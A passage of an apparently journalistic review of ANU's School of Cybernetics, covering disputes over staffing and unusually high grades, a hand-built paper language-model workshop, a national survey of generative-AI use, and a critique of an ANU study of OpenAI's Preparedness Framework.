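Senator David Pocock asked ANU how many people it had hired and promoted during the cuts. The university answered that cybernetics had taken the largest budget cut of any academic unit in its college, including a headcount reduction of about 30 per cent. The Hare Report quotes this answer and compares it with leaked staff numbers, which show that full-time equivalent academic staff rose from 18 to 22 between 2023 and September 2025, while other staff fell from 20 to 8.

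The total fell from 38 to 30, or 21 per cent. This does not necessarily contradict the university, because headcount counts a part-time employee as one person while full-time equivalents count them as a fraction, and the two figures may cover different dates. The leaked data for the School of Computing show a similar overall fall, from 113 to 91, or 19 per cent, but all the losses there were academics. The critics have a stronger point about which staff bore the cuts in cybernetics. ANU's *FAQs* on Renew ANU say the college would meet its 2025 target through vacancies, retirements and attrition, which might explain uneven departures but not a rise in academic staff.

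The critics also object to some academic appointments. The Hare Report says that six staff have no doctorate, and that this breaks a national rule that university teachers must hold a higher qualification than the one they teach. But the national standards accept equivalent professional experience instead. ANU told Woroni that the appointments followed all relevant procedures.

The reported dropout rate of 30 per cent is probably much too high. It is based on the 121 people who have enrolled since 2019, of whom 89 have graduated and 32, or 26 per cent, have not. But The Hare Report also says that 15 students were enrolled at the time of writing and another eight were active without being enrolled. If the 121 include these 23, only nine people, or 7 per cent, have left without the degree. Some of the nine may have received a lesser award, ANU's *Graduate Certificate of Applied Cybernetics*,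 which is open to students who leave after completing half the units.

### The marks

According to the whistleblower's analysis, 91 per cent of the school's grades from 2019 to 2024 were high distinctions, the top grade, 7 per cent were distinctions and 2 per cent were credits. Nobody failed a course or received a bare pass. All 16 students in the first cohort received high distinctions. The whistleblower has since told The Hare Report of evidence that somebody changed marks months after the school posted them. Marks can legitimately change because of late work or appeals, and the article gives no details of the cases.

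ANU told Woroni that small cohorts "often have higher grades", a reply that does not dispute the figures. Small numbers alone are a poor explanation, because they make results more variable in both directions. A class of 16 may happen to be unusually good one year, but the next may be unusually weak, and six years of classes should largely even out. Even if each student had an 80 per cent chance of a top grade, independently of the others, the chance that all 16 would get one is:

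0.8¹⁶ ≈ 0.03

The conditions that often come with a small cohort could matter more. This one has competitive entry, many experienced adults and about six main teachers for at most 20 students. Staff can help with a project until it works, and a teacher who marks against a fixed standard has no reason to force the results into a bell curve. These conditions make high marks plausible, but it is less clear that they can account for 91 per cent. When marks hardly vary, an employer can learn little from them about which graduates are better at what.

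The staff also had an interest in the marks they gave, because the students were helping to develop the experimental course and their success was part of the staff's evidence that it worked. This does not show that anyone marked dishonestly. Outside examiners could settle much of the dispute over marks by marking a sample of old assignments without seeing the original grades.

The whistleblower took the figures to ANU's academic board in 2025, but no decision by the board appears to be public. That August, Claire Fenwicke, editor of the news site Region Canberra, made a freedom of information request for communications about whether the board would investigate. She also asked for the number of students and the proportion of them on government-paid scholarships (Fenwicke 2025, *Cybernetics marking anomaly concerns, Academic Board*). ANU found about 2,500 pages that might be relevant and issued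 a notice of charges in October, but received no reply.

In November, Christensen (2025) told Fenwicke on the university's behalf that the request would take too much work and invited her to narrow it (*Freedom Of Information Request 202500201*). He estimated that assessing the pages at five minutes each would take at least 480 hours, though 2,500 pages at that rate would take about 208 hours. When 14 days passed without an answer, ANU deemed the request withdrawn and released nothing. The outcome is therefore little evidence of what the documents contain.

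The school's best defence of the degree's standards is that it passed a review in 2025 and was reaccredited for another five years. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *2025, Five Years in the Wild* (2025) quotes remarks from the review that the course is "absolutely exemplary" and that more universities "ought to be teaching this". The school does not name the reviewers, and none of the remarks it quotes mentions marks. The review supports the course's content, but ANU accredits its own degrees, as Australian universities normally do, and no outside body has accredited this one. Engineers Australia, which accredits engineering degrees, has not accredited the degree but lends its name to one of the school's scholarships for it.

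## Explaining large language models and advising government

The master's degree is small, so the school reaches most people through its short courses, research reports and media appearances. Much of this public work is now about large language models, AI systems trained on text to predict what comes next. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the day after the school's official opening. The 3A Institute had set out to study machines that act on the physical world, which a chatbot by itself does not do, but chatbots soon became the kind of AI most people knew. In its review of 2025, the school described its AI work as an effort to lead in "AI literacy".

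### A language model made of paper

Ben Swift of the school's Cybernetic Studio developed a workshop in which people build a small language model by hand. In July 2025 he advertised an early version to undergraduates as DIY ChatGPT (Swift 2025, *DIYChatGPT Short Course for ANU Undergraduates*). The school ran it later that year as My First LLM, including at the SXSW festival in Sydney, and now calls it LLMs Unplugged. The method dates back at least to 1913, when the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov counted sequences of letters in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. Around 1950 the American mathematician Claude Shannon used similar counts to generate English text.

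In *LLMs Unplugged* (Swift, 2026), participants start with a short text, often a few pages of a children's book. They put everything in lower case and treat each comma and full stop as a word. Their model is a grid with a row and a column for each word. For each pair of consecutive words in the text, they add a tally mark in the row for the first word and the column for the second.

The workshop's handout uses this text: "See Spot run. See Spot jump. Run, Spot, run. Jump, Spot, jump." It produces the following counts.

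| Current word | see | spot | run | jump | comma | full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| see | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| spot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| jump | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| comma | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| full stop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

To generate text, participants pick a starting word and look along its row. After "see" the only option is "spot". After "spot" there are three options, so they roll a die. With a ten-sided die, for example, 1 or 2 could mean "run", 3 or 4 "jump" and 5 to 8 a comma, with another roll for 9 or 10. They write down the result, find its row and repeat. Starting from "see", the chances of two possible sentences are:

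see spot run. = 1 × 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6

see spot, run. = 1 × 1/2 × 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/12

The model can produce the second sentence, which is not in the original text, because each pair of neighbouring words in it appears there. The dice also show why a chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

This model uses only one word of context. It puts a comma after "see spot" half the time, although the text never does, and it can get stuck on "spot, spot, spot". In a later lesson, participants count what follows each pair of words instead. Only "run" and "jump" follow "see spot", so the stray comma disappears, but the grid grows from 6 rows to 14. The studio also prints models of whole books. According to *LLMs Unplugged*, a project page from the ANU School of Cybernetics, the *Frankenstein* model produces more coherent text with two words of context, but the volume is much thicker.

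Another lesson imitates reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method companies use to shape how chatbots behave. Participants vote on sentences, then add one to the counts that produced those they like and subtract one from the counts that produced those they dislike. If they prefer "see spot run" to "see spot, run", they might add one to the count for "run" after "spot" and subtract one from the count for the comma. The chance of "run" after "spot" then rises from 25 to 50 per cent wherever "spot" appears, including in sentences nobody voted on. Such unintended side effects are also a problem in training real models.

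The choice of training text also matters. In 2026 the Luritja poet Matt Heffernan brought a poem in Luritja, a language of central Australia, to a workshop for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander high school students. The students' models produced new lines in Luritja. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *Luritja resampled* (2026) concludes that a language missing from the training data will also be missing from the output.

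Swift writes that ChatGPT and the paper model "work the same way". This is true of the last step, in which both choose the next word by weighted chance, but misleading about where the weights come from. The paper model looks them up in a table of counts, while a large language model calculates them from a long stretch of earlier text, using billions of adjustable numbers. If someone asks what 17 times 24 is, a table of counts can help only if that calculation was in its training text, but a large model may have learned a way to multiply. In a blog post also called *LLMs Unplugged*, Swift (2025) acknowledged that the activity "doesn't capture everything". He has written further lessons on how real models use context, though most sessions end before reaching them.

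Swift reports that participants most often leave the exercise concluding that language models are "just" doing probability at scale, without reasoning or understanding. The exercise does not support that conclusion, because a system that produces one word at a time may still do a great deal of computation to choose each one. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2025) described early results in which OpenAI's model o3 outperformed many human experts on some tests of programming and reasoning. A public servant who leaves the workshop with the participants' usual conclusion could underestimate both the usefulness and the dangers of AI.

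### Who has attended

Swift's 2026 paper reports about 400 participants, in groups of five to fifty. Most were senior leaders in the Australian Public Service, and the rest included school students and undergraduates. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *How AI writes stories at Duffy Primary* (2026) describes how, in May 2026, about 35 Year 5 pupils at Duffy Primary School in Canberra sorted cut-out words into buckets and drew from them to make sentences. A couple of weeks later, Swift and two colleagues ran much the same activity for political scientists who use language models in their research.

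Nobody appears to have measured what participants learn. Swift says that he and his colleagues had not tested people's understanding before and after the workshop or used a control group. They did survey the political scientists afterwards, and the ANU School of Cybernetics' *LLMs Unplugged for political scientists* (2026) says early responses were "generous about the hands-on approach". This shows that people liked the session, but it is weaker evidence of learning than a test would be. With hundreds of participants, a test would be fairly easy to run. Half could attend the workshop and half an ordinary lecture of the same length, and a month later both groups could be asked to explain why a chatbot invents a reference or to judge which tasks it can be trusted with.

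### The survey of AI use

*AI Adoption in Australia*, by Herrington, Biddle and colleagues (2026), came out in May 2026. In July, the ANU School of Cybernetics publicised a television interview about the study in *How do Australians use AI?* (2026). Three of the study's four authors, including Jessica Herrington, work at the school, and the fourth, Nicholas Biddle, works at ANU's School of Politics and International Relations.

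Researchers surveyed 3,577 adults from an online panel in October 2025, as part of ANU's regular series of opinion polls, and weighted the answers to match the population by age, sex, education and employment. They asked whether people had deliberately used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), what they used it for, what limited their use and who should govern the technology. About half (48.6 per cent) had used it at least once, but use differed greatly between groups.

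| Group | Had used generative AI |
|---|---|
| Under 35 | more than 70% |
| 65 to 74 | 17.2% |
| 75 and over | 12.3% |
| With a degree | 66.7% |
| Had not completed Year 12 | 24.5% |
| In a capital city | 53.2% |
| Outside the capital cities | 39.5% |

People used it most often to look for facts, and 72 per cent of users said it saved them time. Among all respondents, 66 per cent said that concerns about personal data limited their use. Another barrier, cited by 57 per cent, was a lack of training or skills, which supports the school's decision to teach the subject widely.

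The sample is large enough to keep random error small, but people who join online panels may be more interested in technology than others of the same age and education, which would make the estimate of use too high. The figures have also dated quickly. Roy Morgan's *13.6 million Australians now use AI tools like ChatGPT* (2026) found that 58 per cent of Australians aged 14 and over used AI tools in an average four-week period in early 2026. The two surveys covered different ages and asked different questions, so the difference between their results is not an exact measure of growth.

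Herrington and colleagues also ran an experiment in which each respondent imagined reading a document written partly by AI. The researchers randomly varied the supposed author's name, age and profession, whether the respondent knew the author, and how much of the text came from AI. People found the use of AI less acceptable when it had written more of the text or when they had never met the author. Names that suggested a different gender or ethnicity made no detectable difference. More than three-quarters wanted the document labelled. The paper is inconsistent on whether a smaller share of AI text made people more or less likely to want a label.

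The survey asked people whether each of six parties should be responsible for governing generative AI, and they could agree with several. Government had the highest support, at 66 per cent, and an independent authority the lowest, at 48 per cent. The television story, which the school reproduced on its website, gave the wrong impression of this result by saying that almost half of Australians believe an independent watchdog should be established. It correctly reported that about eight in ten people were concerned about generative AI in politics.

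According to its subtitle, the study was a partnership between Google and ANU. Google sells generative AI, so it has an interest in how the public sees the technology, but several findings would be unwelcome to a technology company. For example, only 43 per cent of respondents trusted such companies to develop or manage generative AI responsibly.

The research also included interviews with 15 senior people about how their organisations use AI. The researchers found them through their own networks, and the nine organisations included ANU and two early partners of the 3A Institute, KPMG and CSIRO. The interviews can suggest why organisations adopt AI, but they are a poor guide to how common those reasons are.

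### Advice to government

Bell's main route into government was the Prime Minister's National Science and Technology Council, which she joined at the end of 2018. In *Cybernetics and the future of policy*, an interview from the school's opening, How reported that Bell hoped the school would encourage policymakers to think about whole systems too. Bell also admitted that people in cybernetics need to get better at metrics. The interview describes a way of thinking about policy but gives no example of a decision that this thinking changed.

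The clearest product of this connection is *Generative AI*, a report from early 2023. Ed Husic, then the Minister for Industry and Science, asked for it in February, the council commissioned it, and it was delivered in March, according to Australia's Chief Scientist. Bell was one of four lead authors, with Jean Burgess, Julian Thomas and Shazia Sadiq. Another 24 experts contributed and seven people reviewed it, according to the project page. The report examined the opportunities and risks of large language models over the next two, five and ten years, and the strategies other advanced economies had adopted since ChatGPT appeared.

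The government wanted advice within weeks, so it needed people who already knew the subject, and its request shows that ministers and officials regarded Bell as one of them. No one has publicly traced a change in law or policy to the report. The Chief Scientist's page refers readers to the industry department's discussion paper on safe and responsible AI, but includes no claim that the report influenced it.

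The school also teaches officials directly. It says hundreds of people took its short courses in 2025, many of them public servants. It recommends the two-hour version of LLMs Unplugged to everyone in the Australian Public Service, and the government's AI website advertised a session in May 2026 for A$250 a person (*LLMs Unplugged*). The courses could affect policy through many small decisions, such as which AI tool a department buys or what it lets staff type into one. These effects would be hard to trace, and the school's accounts of the courses give no examples.

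### Work on AI safety

The school's review of 2025 also mentions Angie Abdilla's contribution to the first *International AI Safety Report*, which it describes as a collaboration with over 100 writers from 30 countries. Her role was smaller than this suggests. The report does not list her among the 96 experts it credits, but names her under "Special Thanks" as one of seven people and organisations that provided support, comments and feedback. Its civil society reviewers also include Old Ways New, the organisation whose website hosts her publications. Australia's representative on the expert panel was Bronwyn Fox of the University of New South Wales.

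Daniell, the school's director, and Lorenn Ruster, one of its first doctoral graduates, made a more substantial contribution when they and four others wrote a study of OpenAI's safety policy. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri et al., 2025) analyses the April 2025 version of the document in which OpenAI explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities and decides on safeguards. Sam Coggins, the first author, works elsewhere at ANU.

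The paper classified the policy's provisions by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action, in order to separate what the policy appears to promise from what it lets people do. A road sign, for example, requests that drivers slow down, while a device that limits the car's speed demands it. The paper then compared the policy with a catalogue of 24 categories of AI risk. The policy requested some evaluation in three categories and some research in another three. It only allowed evaluation in the other 18, and it demanded none in any category. It also allowed OpenAI's chief executive to reject the recommendations of the company's safety advisers.

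Unlike the institute's six themes, this method provides a way to grade the answer to a question such as who can override a system, which makes a weak safeguard easier to spot.

Some of the conclusions go too far. No voluntary policy can demand anything in the authors' sense, because the company can always ignore it, so readers cannot use this finding to tell a careful company from a careless one. The authors also say the policy "encourages" the release of systems with a medium capability for severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Their evidence is that OpenAI dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because those labels had played no part in its operations. That looks more like permission than encouragement. They studied only documents, and OpenAI may do more or less testing than its policy requests.

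ANU lists a peer-reviewed version from June 2026, with a seventh author and a more cautious title that omits the claim about guarantees. The obvious next step is to apply the scale to several companies' policies and check whether the companies with higher grades test their models more thoroughly.
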